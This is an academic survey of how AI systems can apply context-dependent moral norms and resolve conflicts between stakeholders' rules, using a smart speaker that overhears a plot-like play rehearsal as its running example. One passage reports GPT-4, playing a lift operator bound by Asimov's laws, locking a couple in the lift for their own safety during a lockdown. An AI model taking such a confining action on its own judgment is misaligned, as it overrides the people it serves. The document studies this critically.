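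One reply draws on W. D. Ross's 1930 work on moral duties. "Do not break your promises" can mean that breaking a promise is always wrong, which Dancy calls an absolute principle. Two absolute principles cannot both be true if one makes an act right and the other makes the same act wrong. But the sentence can also mean that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other considerations may outweigh it. Ross understood moral principles in this second way and called them prima facie duties.

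A principle of Ross's kind needs far fewer exceptions. "Vehicles endanger people on foot, which counts against letting them in" is still true when the ambulance arrives, so it needs no clause about emergencies. The injured person's need counts in favor of letting the ambulance in. The tradeoff is that Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what people ought to do overall.

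Dancy does not think this goes far enough, because a reason that normally counts in favour of an action may sometimes fail to do so. He gives the example of promising not to keep your next three promises.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that even if Dancy is right about holism, reasons may depend on context and still follow rules. There could be a finite number of considerations that count as reasons, and a finite number of conditions that switch them on and off in regular ways. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), they call the argument from holism to particularism unsound or question-begging.

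Dancy's example of the drug illustrates their point. Two rules describe it: if something looks red, believe that it is red, but if you have taken the drug, believe that it is blue. The same appearance supports opposite conclusions in different contexts, as Dancy says, yet the list of rules is finite and short. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) develops a logic for such reasons, including cases in which one consideration stops another from counting at all.

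In *Particular Reasons* (2007), Selim Berker raises a different problem for particularists. He describes them as holding that no finite account can capture when a feature is a reason or how the reasons in a situation combine into a duty. He argues that this leaves them without a coherent idea of what a reason is. It is hard to explain what "counting in favour" of an act means without some account of how reasons combine.

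These replies show that context-dependent reasons are compatible with a finite set of principles, but not that such a set exists, let alone that a household, a manufacturer and a legislator could write it down. McKeever and Ridge also argue that wise people could not judge new cases reliably unless moral reasons followed a pattern. But some philosophers reject this argument because people seem to gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles.

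The designer of a smart speaker does not have to wait for this dispute to end. Dancy himself thinks past cases are useful because they show what to look out for. He objects only to assuming that what mattered in one case must matter in the same way in the next. His objection applies to context-free rules, which fix a verdict regardless of circumstances that could change it, and McKeever and Ridge do not need to defend such rules.

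A smart speaker that follows the context-free rule "If you hear people planning to kill, call the police" will call the police on people rehearsing a play in which the characters plan a killing. The principle "A danger to many lives counts strongly in favour of calling the police" avoids this mistake, because the play puts nobody in danger. If the plot is real, the principle tells the speaker to weigh the danger against the household's interest in privacy. The speaker still has to work out whether the people in the living room are acting and how much privacy should count.

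## Making norms depend on context

The play rehearsal and a real plot may sound identical to a smart speaker, so it needs a way to consider the circumstances before it acts. A designer can have it classify the situation first, switch rules when the context changes, follow a principle learned from past cases, or use a language model to interpret written principles. Any of these can handle the rehearsal if somebody has anticipated it, but it is harder to make the speaker act well in situations nobody has anticipated.

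### Classifying the situation first

The table in the previous section mapped each situation directly to a verdict. Liao and colleagues also describe a two-table version, an idea scholars often attribute to the legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who wrote about prima facie duties). The first table uses constitutive norms to list the features of each situation, and the second uses regulative norms to list what to do when certain features are present. Permissive norms go into a further table of exceptions.

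Intermediate features greatly reduce the number of norms needed. Suppose a country has 5 ways to get married and attaches 20 rights and duties to marriage. Connecting every way of marrying directly to every right and duty takes 100 norms. If the law first defines who counts as married, it needs only 25.

For the speaker, the feature in the middle is "threat". When it hears the rehearsal, it goes through three steps:

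1. It records the brute facts, which are that several voices have named a target and a date.
2. It applies a constitutive norm under which such words count as a threat.
3. It applies every norm about threats, so it collects data without permission and alerts the police.

The designer can prevent this by adding one exception at step 2, under which words that people read from a script do not count as a threat. Neither the household's norm on reporting nor the manufacturer's norm on collecting data would then apply, and nobody would have to edit either one. A permissive norm in the law, allowing the speaker to leave a threat unreported when nobody is in danger, would do less, because the rehearsal would still count as a threat and the manufacturer's norm would still apply.

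The drawback is that whoever defines the feature gains power over everyone's norms. Liao and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders may share one set of features. In that case, a manufacturer that got "threat" defined to include any mention of a bomb would also gain more permission to collect data. If the stakeholders keep separate definitions, the smart speaker may conclude both that there is a threat and that there is none.

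The method can also fail without anyone noticing. If no constitutive norm covers a situation, the speaker falls back on its default program, so it cannot distinguish an overlooked situation from one that everyone judged harmless.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a numerical middle layer. Each stored scenario becomes a matrix recording how much each moral aim matters under each circumstance. The agent compares a new scenario with the stored ones by adding up the differences between their entries, and assigns it to the group that matches best. It therefore always has an answer, even when the best match is poor. A designer could set a maximum distance beyond which the speaker has to ask a person. That would catch very unusual scenarios, but probably not the rehearsal, because its matrix would be very similar to those of real plots.

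### Switching rules when the context changes

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) change the values an agent reasons with while keeping its method of ethical reasoning the same. They give the agent a default set of values and a list of contexts. Each context is a pair $\langle \varphi, f \rangle$, where $\varphi$ is a logical formula and $f$ is an update that the agent applies to its values when $\varphi$ is true.

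Their simplest example is a smart home that decides every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Having the light off is worth 1 point because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off the light scores $1 - 10 = -9$, so the light stays on. At night it scores $1 + 0 = 1$, so the light goes off. The light also goes off during the day, because people can see without it.

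Dennis and colleagues built this into a program called JUNO, which repeats the following cycle:

1. It takes in new observations and draws conclusions from them.
2. It returns to its default values.
3. It applies the update of every context whose guard is now true.
4. It passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which returns the permissible actions.
5. It carries out one of these actions, or does nothing if there are none.

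The same contexts can be used with different ethical theories. If noisy children disturb a parent who wants to watch television, a utilitarian version of JUNO turns on the games console to keep them quiet. A Kantian version does not, because this would use the children merely as a means. The Kantian version does turn on the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, since the children benefit from that.

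The main attraction is that a designer can prove things about such an agent. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a program goes through every possible combination and sequence of contexts and looks for one that violates a stated requirement. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. This would be useful when a household changes its settings and wants to know what it has broken. They proved the following requirement for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent:

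$$\Box(B(\text{fire}) \Rightarrow \Diamond D(\text{evacuate}))$$

In words, it is always the case ($\Box$) that if the agent believes there is a fire ($B$), it eventually ($\Diamond$) attempts to evacuate the house ($D$).

The proof is about what the agent believes, so it does not cover fires that the agent fails to detect. A designer could similarly prove that the speaker always alerts the police when it believes there is a threat. During the rehearsal the speaker does believe there is a threat, so the proof guarantees that it will call the police.

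Suppose the designer anticipates rehearsals and changes the guard to "threat and not rehearsal". JUNO treats anything missing from its beliefs as false, so if the speaker doesn't detect that the actors are reading from a script, "not rehearsal" evaluates to true and the police still come.

The designer could instead list "threat" and "rehearsal" as separate contexts. JUNO does not allow contexts that can occur together to give the same item different values, so the designer would have to decide in advance what value an alert has when both apply. This rule makes the designer consider overlaps, but only between listed contexts. Dennis and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle contexts that conflict.

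JUNO falls back on doing nothing when no action is permissible, but the utilitarian reasoner always permits the highest-scoring action, so this fallback does not safeguard new cases either.

### Learning a principle from agreed cases

Both methods described so far need somebody to write the rules. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, instead start from cases on which ethicists agree and have a program work out the principle behind them. They build on W. D. Ross's idea that duties can outweigh each other. Ross's followers offered no general rule for deciding which duty takes precedence, and the program is meant to find a rule for a particular area of life.

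An action becomes a list of whole numbers, one per duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the difference between the list for the better action and the list for the worse one. Suppose the speaker has two duties, to prevent harm and to protect privacy, and ethicists have agreed on two cases:

| Case | Report (harm, privacy) | Stay silent (harm, privacy) | Better action | Difference |
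|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real plot | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | Report | (4, −2) |
| Family quarrel | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Stay silent | (0, 2) |

Anderson and Anderson's program, GenEth, begins with a principle that counts every action as at least as good as every other. It then narrows the principle until it accepts all the agreed cases and rejects all their reversals. One principle that fits these two cases is that action $a$ is better than action $b$ if

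$$\Delta\text{harm} \geq 1 \quad\text{or}\quad (\Delta\text{harm} \geq 0 \text{ and } \Delta\text{privacy} \geq 1),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better $a$ does than $b$ on that duty.

The rehearsal endangers nobody, so its numbers match those for the family quarrel, and the speaker stays silent without needing a written exception for plays.

But something has to set the harm value to zero. Anderson and Anderson tried an earlier version of their approach on a small robot that reminded patients to take their medicine, and a human overseer entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Nobody can do that for every conversation in a living room. If the speaker estimates harm from the words it hears, it will assign the rehearsal the same values as a real plot.

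A principle learned from a few cases can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see from its numbers. The principle learned from these two cases implies that preventing even 1 point of harm justifies any loss of privacy, which the ethicists never said. The speaker would therefore report teenagers who plan to throw eggs at a neighbour's house.

Anderson and Anderson's own example has a similar gap. From six driving cases, GenEth learned a principle for when a car should take control from its driver. The principle ranks one action above another if it scores at least 1 point higher on either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Steering back scores higher on staying in lane and letting the driver swerve scores higher on preventing harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge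 that six cases do not cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. Adding the swerving driver would probably fix this problem, but only if someone thinks to include it.

GenEth is better at finding missing features once somebody submits the right case. If ethicists gave the rehearsal the same numbers as the plot but the opposite verdict, the program would detect a contradiction. The ethicists would then have to name a difference between them, such as whether anyone is in danger.

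#### Do people agree on how machines should treat them?

The method depends on agreement, and Anderson and Anderson expect plenty of it. They think people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how people ought to treat each other. They also think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

Their evidence is a test of 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers from five ethicists, 123 (88%) matched the system's. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

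This result is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the system. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The test also had no questions about how people should treat each other for comparison, so it could not show that agreement is more likely on questions about machines.

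One finding weakly supports them. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind, a question about how one person should treat another. But this was one of four topics, and there were five respondents.

The claim seems plausible for a robot that reminds someone to take a pill, since hardly anyone else has a stake in it. It is less plausible for the speaker, because whether to report a recorded threat depends on what a household owes to strangers, and people disagree about that even when no machine is involved. In OpenAI's survey, people also disagreed about what chatbots should write on political and sexual subjects. A rule that machines should stay out of such disputes would be hard to apply to the speaker, because keeping quiet about a plot is also a decision.

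### Giving written principles to a language model

A language model can apply a principle in ordinary language without anyone turning it into features, guards or numbers. The designer stores the text of the principles. For each new case, the speaker sends the model the principles and a transcript, and the model returns a verdict. Given the earlier principle about danger to many lives, the model may detect that the actors repeat their lines and laugh when they get one wrong, even though no stakeholder mentioned plays.

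Delphi, an early system released in 2021, gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday acts. It learned from people's judgments and did not use principles that a stakeholder could read and amend. More recent experiments test how models apply written rules.

#### Evidence that models understand what a rule is for

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, which is what made the ban on vehicles in the park so difficult. They used that rule and three others, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which is meant to keep out unruly pets. A guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and an unruly monkey does the reverse. They compared 115 people with four models, and wrote some of the cases after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised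 those cases.

Both the wording and the purpose affected every model's verdicts, as they did people's. In a second experiment with four newer models, the correlation between the models' average verdicts and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.775.

This is good evidence that models can handle an unfamiliar case roughly as an average person would. But the models' answers varied less than people's did. A speaker whose stakeholders disagree about guide dogs would get something close to the average opinion, with little sign that people disagree.

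#### The same principle, different models

Agreement is lower between individual models applying vaguer principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

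They also describe GPT-4 playing a lift operator bound by Asimov's laws. When it heard that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. Both decisions were interpretations of "do not allow a human to come to harm".

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such disagreement comes from the model rather than chance. They gave several models the same principle and two chatbot answers, and asked which answer the principle favoured. When two different models both judged that the principle applied, they picked the same answer 73% of the time. A single model asked repeatedly picked the same answer about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement arises even without changing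 the model.

A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed in only 73% of cases. They conclude that such a list is not yet a decision rule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares this leeway with the discretion of judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases nobody anticipated. But case law develops slowly, which leaves time for review and correction, while a model can repeat the same interpretation across millions of conversations at once.

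#### One rule at a time or all together

A model may also interpret a rule differently when other rules accompany it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026; this is Michel Liao, not the Beishui Liao who worked on the Jiminy) tested six models on 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged the conversations against each rule separately and against the whole list at once. A conversation that breaks any one rule also breaks the list, so the two procedures should agree.

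Checking a conversation against two rules together gave a different result from checking each rule separately in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, this rose to 40–80%. The models were nearly always more lenient when given the whole list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole list.

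It is unclear which verdict is right. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it checks one rule alone. If its errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations when it checks 57 rules separately. Some of the increase may come from such false alarms. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues do not claim to know the correct verdicts, and say that a designer could reasonably change either procedure to match the other.

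One reason to keep stakeholders' norms in separate lists within a shared ethical base is to let a new owner's norms replace the old owner's without affecting anything else. But if a model reads all the lists together, changing the household's norms may also change how it interprets the legal norms.

#### The same case, told differently

Models respond to the circumstances of a case, as the designer wanted, but they may respond to the wrong ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. It then varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. Most of these changes made models 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

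A survey of 132 people found shifts similar in size to the models', but for different reasons. People responded most when the victim was a relative, whereas most models responded most to the benefits. Neither pattern is obviously right for the speaker. A household may want it to act faster if the plotters mention the station the family's daughter uses, while the law presumably treats every station the same. The stakeholders have to decide which circumstances should count, rather than leaving that choice to the model.

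The model's verdict also depends on how the designer asks the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept the dilemmas the same but changed how they were told and what instructions the model received. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed. A summary that begins "three people are planning to bomb a station" may therefore get a different verdict from one that begins "three friends are reading aloud", even if the rest is identical.

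#### Making the verdicts more consistent

Clearer wording can reduce disagreement about how a rule applies. In a study by He and colleagues, a program rewrote five rules so that different interpretations would lead to the same verdict. One rule required responses to "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights. The new version said responses must not infringe on those rights, and disagreement fell by more than two thirds. But the change may have made the rule narrower, since someone can fail to respect your privacy without infringing on it. The researchers asked seven people to check the selected revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning.

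Liao, Nadeem and colleagues trained one model to make its verdict on the whole list match its separate verdicts, which cut inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the list also helped, and the best versions added rules about which other rules take priority.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes another option, which is to supplement written principles with cases that people from varied backgrounds have decided, much as courts rely on precedents. This would add the most useful part of Anderson and Anderson's method without having to represent every case as a list of numbers.

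A model's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained by arguing about moral questions. After the training, changing the order of the options reversed its verdict on very ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it recognised ambiguity only slightly more often (19.1% of cases, up from 16.0%) and became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem.

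### Which methods notice that a case is new

Two-step classification and context switches can detect a new case when none of the stored norms or guards applies to it. As designed, both then use their defaults without treating this as a warning. It would be easy to have the speaker ask a person instead, at least when it detects something alarming. But this would not help with the rehearsal, because the norm on threats does apply there.

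A learned principle produces a verdict for any case described in numbers. The designer can check whether it ranks each of two actions above the other, as with the swerving driver, and can compare a new case with the stored ones. Neither check would distinguish a rehearsal from a real plot if both had the same numbers.

Only the language model might notice the script without being told to look for one. It can also answer "unsure" if the designer allows this, as Liao, Nadeem and colleagues did. Otherwise it will usually give a verdict anyway, and nobody can prove in advance that it will hesitate when it should. As He and colleagues point out, the usual way of training models on written principles includes no check on whether a principle applies.

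A sensible design would probably combine these methods. The language model would only classify the conversation as a threat, not a threat, or "unsure", and explicit norms would determine what follows. The designer could then use model checking on everything after the classification. If the result is "unsure", the speaker could ask the people in the living room whether they are rehearsing a play, but people who were really plotting would also say yes.

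## Finding contradictions and removing those caused by missing exceptions

Even when the smart speaker correctly recognises a real plot, its norms can contradict each other. The household wants it to protect users' privacy and also to report grave threats. If whoever wrote the privacy norm forgot to add "unless lives are at stake", the designer can remove the contradiction by adding that exception. But if the daughter wrote the norm and meant it to have no exceptions, no rewording will satisfy everyone.

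The designer has to find the contradictions before sorting them into these two groups. Six norms form only 15 pairs, which a person can check by hand. One published rule set, for a system that assists elderly and disabled people, has 39 rules, which form 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three.

### Three kinds of overlap

In 1958 Alf Ross classified contradictions by how far two norms overlap. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, apply his scheme to the behaviour that each norm governs. In the speaker's case, the three kinds could look like this:

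- **Total overlap:** one norm requires the speaker to alert the police, and another forbids it to alert the police.
- **One inside the other:** one norm forbids sharing recordings with anyone, and another requires sharing them with the police.
- **Partial overlap:** one norm forbids sharing recordings from the bedroom, and another requires sharing a recording of the threat. They overlap only for bedroom recordings of the threat.

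Two instructions contradict each other only if the circumstances in which they apply also overlap. In one of Olson and colleagues' examples, your sister tells you that you must help her cook on Monday and that you cannot help her cook in the morning. These instructions contradict each other only on Monday morning.

Norms that overlap do not always conflict, because an obligation often leaves a choice about how to fulfil it. If you must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables, you can cook something else. If the kitchen microphone also recorded the threat, the speaker can send that recording without using the bedroom one. If only the bedroom microphone picked it up, the speaker cannot obey both norms. Whether two norms conflict may therefore depend on facts that neither of them mentions.

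A prohibition leaves no such choice. A general ban on sharing recordings covers every way of sharing them, so it conflicts with a specific obligation to share. Olson and colleagues resolve the conflict by giving priority to the later statement. If your sister forbids you to cook vegetables and then asks for help cooking them, her request is an exception to the ban. If she asks for help first, the later ban cancels the request.

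For this reason, Olson and colleagues call the common policy of preferring the more specific norm a red herring. They argue that when the specific norm wins regardless of which came first, the two norms did not contradict each other. The argument is convincing for one person who changes her mind, but it is less useful for a shared ethical base, because a manufacturer's norm should not override a household's just because the manufacturer wrote it later. Olson and colleagues leave merging different people's norms to future work.

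### Searching for a situation in which the rules clash

SLEEC rules, the kind that Townsend and colleagues derived from principles such as dignity, each require a response to an event, often within a time limit, unless an exception applies. Because the rules share this form, software can search them for contradictions. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) translates the rules into logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements all true at once.

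To test a rule, the tool adds a statement that the rule's triggering event occurs. The checker then looks for a course of events in which this happens and the agent obeys every rule. If there is none, the rule contradicts the others whenever it applies. Suppose a care robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed user asks, but must keep them closed for 40 minutes after any such request. It will break one of these rules every time a dressed user asks.

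Other contradictions depend on timing. In another of their examples, which is rather artificial, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must not open them for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks it to. Suppose it calls for support at 10:00 and the user asks at 10:10, when the curtains are still closed. The robot has to open them by 10:40, but the ban lasts until then, so it can't obey both rules. If the user had asked at 10:05, the ban would have ended at 10:35, leaving the robot five minutes to open them.

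The tool finds such cases by searching for a moment when an event triggers a rule but another obligation already blocks the response that rule requires. Every contradiction it finds this way is real. But Feng and colleagues leave out a class of contradictions that arise without a blocked response, so finding no contradictions does not prove that there are none.

They tried the tool on nine systems, including a dressing robot, a forest-protection agent and a program that monitors drivers' attention. Eight stakeholders, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, had written 233 rules for these systems. The tool found 20 contradictions that arise only in particular situations, eight of them in the driver-monitoring rules. It found no rule that contradicted the others in every situation, probably because the stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand.

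Each of the 20 contradictions involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts that the system tracked. A person reading the rules could easily miss them. The tool checked each system in less than a minute. The stakeholders liked its explanations, but this is weak evidence because they were co-authors of the paper.

The tool also found 38 gaps, where the rules allowed something that the stakeholders considered harmful. There were almost twice as many gaps as contradictions. But the tool can find a gap only after somebody has described the harm, so it would not have warned the household about the play rehearsal.

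The stakeholders decided how to repair each problem. About 60% of their changes added a rule, 23% refined an existing rule, and 10% deleted one.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the tool and gives a more worrying example. A care robot must call the emergency services within five minutes of a smoke alarm, but it may not call them for a person lying on the floor who does not consent. If the alarm sounds while that person is on the floor, the robot cannot obey both rules. Whoever wrote the consent rule probably did not think of fires, and so left out an exception for them.

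The new version shows only the facts relevant to a contradiction. In a trial with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, all four understood and resolved problems faster with it. Some of the improvement came from autocomplete, which was also new.

Such a tool detects a clash when one rule requires an event and another forbids the same event, so a designer using it for the smart speaker has to be careful with vocabulary. If the household's rules require "alert the authorities" and forbid "share a recording", the tool will miss the clash until somebody states that alerting the authorities involves sharing the recording.

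### Stress-testing rules in ordinary language

A satisfiability checker cannot read principles such as "respect everyone's privacy", which is how people usually write rules for language models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, use disagreement between models as a warning sign instead. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and proceeded as follows:

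1. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write a user request that sets the two values against each other.
2. They added versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values.
3. They collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. They had Claude 4 Opus score how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for).
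5. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values produced the larger one.

A user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks a model for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The model can do as the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision.

At least two models clearly disagreed in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 such scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000. The researchers designed the scenarios to be hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Some of the disagreement also reflects different companies' choices. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

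The more useful test checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models, including o3, itself one of the five tested, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed in the same scenario in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. In one case, the principle of assuming the user's best intentions favoured answering, but the safety restrictions favoured refusing.

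Looking for scenarios where all five models fail is a reasonable way to find suspicious cases, but it does not prove a contradiction, because a sixth answer might have complied. The result also depends heavily on the judges, who agreed with each other only 68–77% of the time. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

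In one case, the judges disagreed about an answer to a parent who wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The OpenAI judge, o3, accepted the answer because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The judges may also have missed violations, because they read the whole Model Spec at once, and Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found that models are more lenient when they do so.

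Disagreement between models can't reveal a contradiction that they all resolve in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusing followed the Model Spec's principles on factual accuracy but broke its principle that no topic is off limits.

A designer could use the same approach for the speaker by generating conversations in which privacy conflicts with safety and having several models decide what to do. The family would then need to review only the conversations the models disagreed about most.

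### Narrowing the more general rule

Once the designer has found a contradiction, a missing exception may explain it. Ozaki and colleagues, whose police robot catches a child smoking where it is forbidden, developed a method for such cases. One stakeholder has supplied a police rule and another a parents rule:

$$\text{illegal activity} \rightarrow \text{call the police}$$

$$\text{illegal activity} \wedge \text{child} \rightarrow \text{alert the parents}$$

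The stakeholders agree that the robot should not do both, since the police would have to contact the parents anyway. They also agree that nobody is both a child and an adult. Ozaki and colleagues call these agreements the stakeholders' background knowledge.

The parents rule has the same condition as the police rule and one more, so it is more specific. Under a traditional legal principle, a special law overrides a general one. The method therefore treats the parents rule as an exception and narrows the police rule:

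$$\text{illegal activity} \wedge \text{adult} \rightarrow \text{call the police}$$

The robot now alerts the child's parents, and it still calls the police about adults. This is Hare's approach of writing exceptions into the rules, which Horty thought would make them unwieldy.

The new condition is "adult" rather than "not a child" because the method uses Horn rules, in which one or more conditions joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion. Horn rules are easy for a computer to process, but they have no "not", so the program has to use the alternatives to "child" that the background knowledge lists. If that list includes teenagers as well as adults, the program writes a police rule for each. If the list omits teenagers, neither stakeholder's rule covers them any more.

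The narrowed rule also fails when the robot cannot tell how old someone is. The original police rule covered a masked shoplifter, but the new one applies only once the robot has established that the shoplifter is an adult.

#### What counts as a common ground

Ozaki and colleagues call the result a common ground if it meets six conditions. In plain words:

1. No rule's conditions lead to two incompatible conclusions.
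2. If the stakeholders' rules already fit together, the common ground consists of those rules unchanged.
3. The common ground never reverses a stakeholder's rule by drawing the opposite conclusion from the same conditions.
4. Every rule in it follows from a rule that some stakeholder supplied.
5. Some version of every stakeholder's rule survives.
6. It adds no restriction that has nothing to do with a contradiction.

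The sixth condition rules out silly repairs. Without it, the program could narrow the police rule to "call the police if there is illegal activity and the battery is low". That would remove the contradiction in most cases, even though the contradiction has nothing to do with the battery.

The algorithm that builds a common ground starts by putting all the rules together. It then repeats a short loop:

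1. Find a specific rule that triggers a more general one with an incompatible conclusion, either directly or through a chain of other rules. If the chain contains a rule that itself needs narrowing, deal with that one first.
2. Look for conditions that the specific rule has and the general rule lacks, such as "child".
3. Replace the general rule with versions that each add one alternative to such a condition, such as "adult", and keep the versions that fit with the other rules.
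4. Stop if no contradictions remain, and otherwise start again.

The algorithm handles the smoking child example in a single pass. Ozaki and colleagues prove that it always finds a common ground if the rules are acyclic (no chain of rules leads from a conclusion back to its own conditions), non-redundant (no rule follows from the others), and not in conflict, which in this method means that adding a condition can resolve each contradiction. If the rules fail any of these requirements, there may be no common ground.

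The running time grows at most with the fourth power of the size of the rules and background knowledge. Doubling the size could multiply the time by 16, which is still manageable for a household's norms.

#### When narrowing cannot help

Suppose one stakeholder wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity, and another wants it to alert the parents instead. Both rules are equally general, so neither can be added to the other as an exception. This is a true conflict, and Ozaki and colleagues would ask the stakeholders to consider whether they have overlooked any exceptions.

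Exceptions can also leave a rule with no cases to cover. For example, one stakeholder might want the parents alerted if the offender is supervised, another might want them alerted if the offender is unsupervised, and a third might want the police called in every case. Either of the first two rules could be an exception to the police rule, but if both are, the police rule never applies.

There can also be more than one common ground. Ozaki and colleagues give an abstract example that closely matches the following case. Suppose the household wants the speaker to stay silent both about threatening words from a television and about those in a rehearsal, while the law requires it to report threatening words. The algorithm can narrow the law's rule to live speech or to occasions when nobody is rehearsing, and either result counts as a common ground.

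Neither is good enough. If the program narrows the law's rule to live speech, a rehearsal in the living room still triggers both that rule and the household's rule on rehearsals. The algorithm accepts the narrowed rule because it checks only whether the conditions of one rule are enough to trigger another. Live speech need not be a rehearsal, and the program has no information that rehearsals are live, so it treats the two rules as compatible. Reporting threats only when the speech is live and nobody is rehearsing would solve the problem, but the algorithm adds at most one condition to a rule.

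In Ross's scheme, the method handles pairs of rules where one rule's conditions fall entirely within the other's, but it misses pairs whose conditions only partly overlap. A designer should therefore also run a satisfiability checker on the common ground.

### Dropping norms before deployment

Joyce's method also removes contradictions before anyone uses the agent, but it can drop whole norms. It starts with a graph in which each point is a norm and each line connects two norms that conflict. A standard algorithm then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. The agent can therefore follow all the norms of any one colour without conflict.

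The designer chooses how to score the colours, for instance by how recent the norms are, how much authority their authors have, or how many norms share the colour. The agent keeps the norms of the best-scoring colour. An improved version also restores any other norm that doesn't conflict with those already kept. Joyce proves that the result is always free of conflicts.

For the speaker, the norm on protecting privacy conflicts with the norms on reporting threats and collecting data without permission, which do not conflict with each other. Two colours are therefore enough, one for privacy and one for the other two norms. If the designer scores each colour by its number of norms, privacy scores one and the other colour scores two, so the speaker permanently drops its privacy norm. It then has no privacy norm even on an ordinary evening, when nobody has made a threat and there is no conflict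 to resolve.

Joyce has a milder version that curtails norms but keeps them all in some form. The agent follows a curtailed norm except when a more important norm applies and the agent can follow it. For example, one norm requires an agent to work from 9:00 to 17:00, and another requires it to take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00. If lunch has priority, the agent works from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 17:00. If work has priority, the lunch norm stays on the list but has no effect.

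Curtailing the speaker's privacy norm would produce a sensible rule, which is to protect privacy unless there is a threat to report or investigate. This is close to what Ozaki and colleagues do, but curtailing sets priority by the designer's scoring, whereas they set it by which rule is more specific. Curtailing could therefore settle the case where one rule calls for the police and an equally general rule calls for the parents, but only because the designer has decided whose rule matters more.

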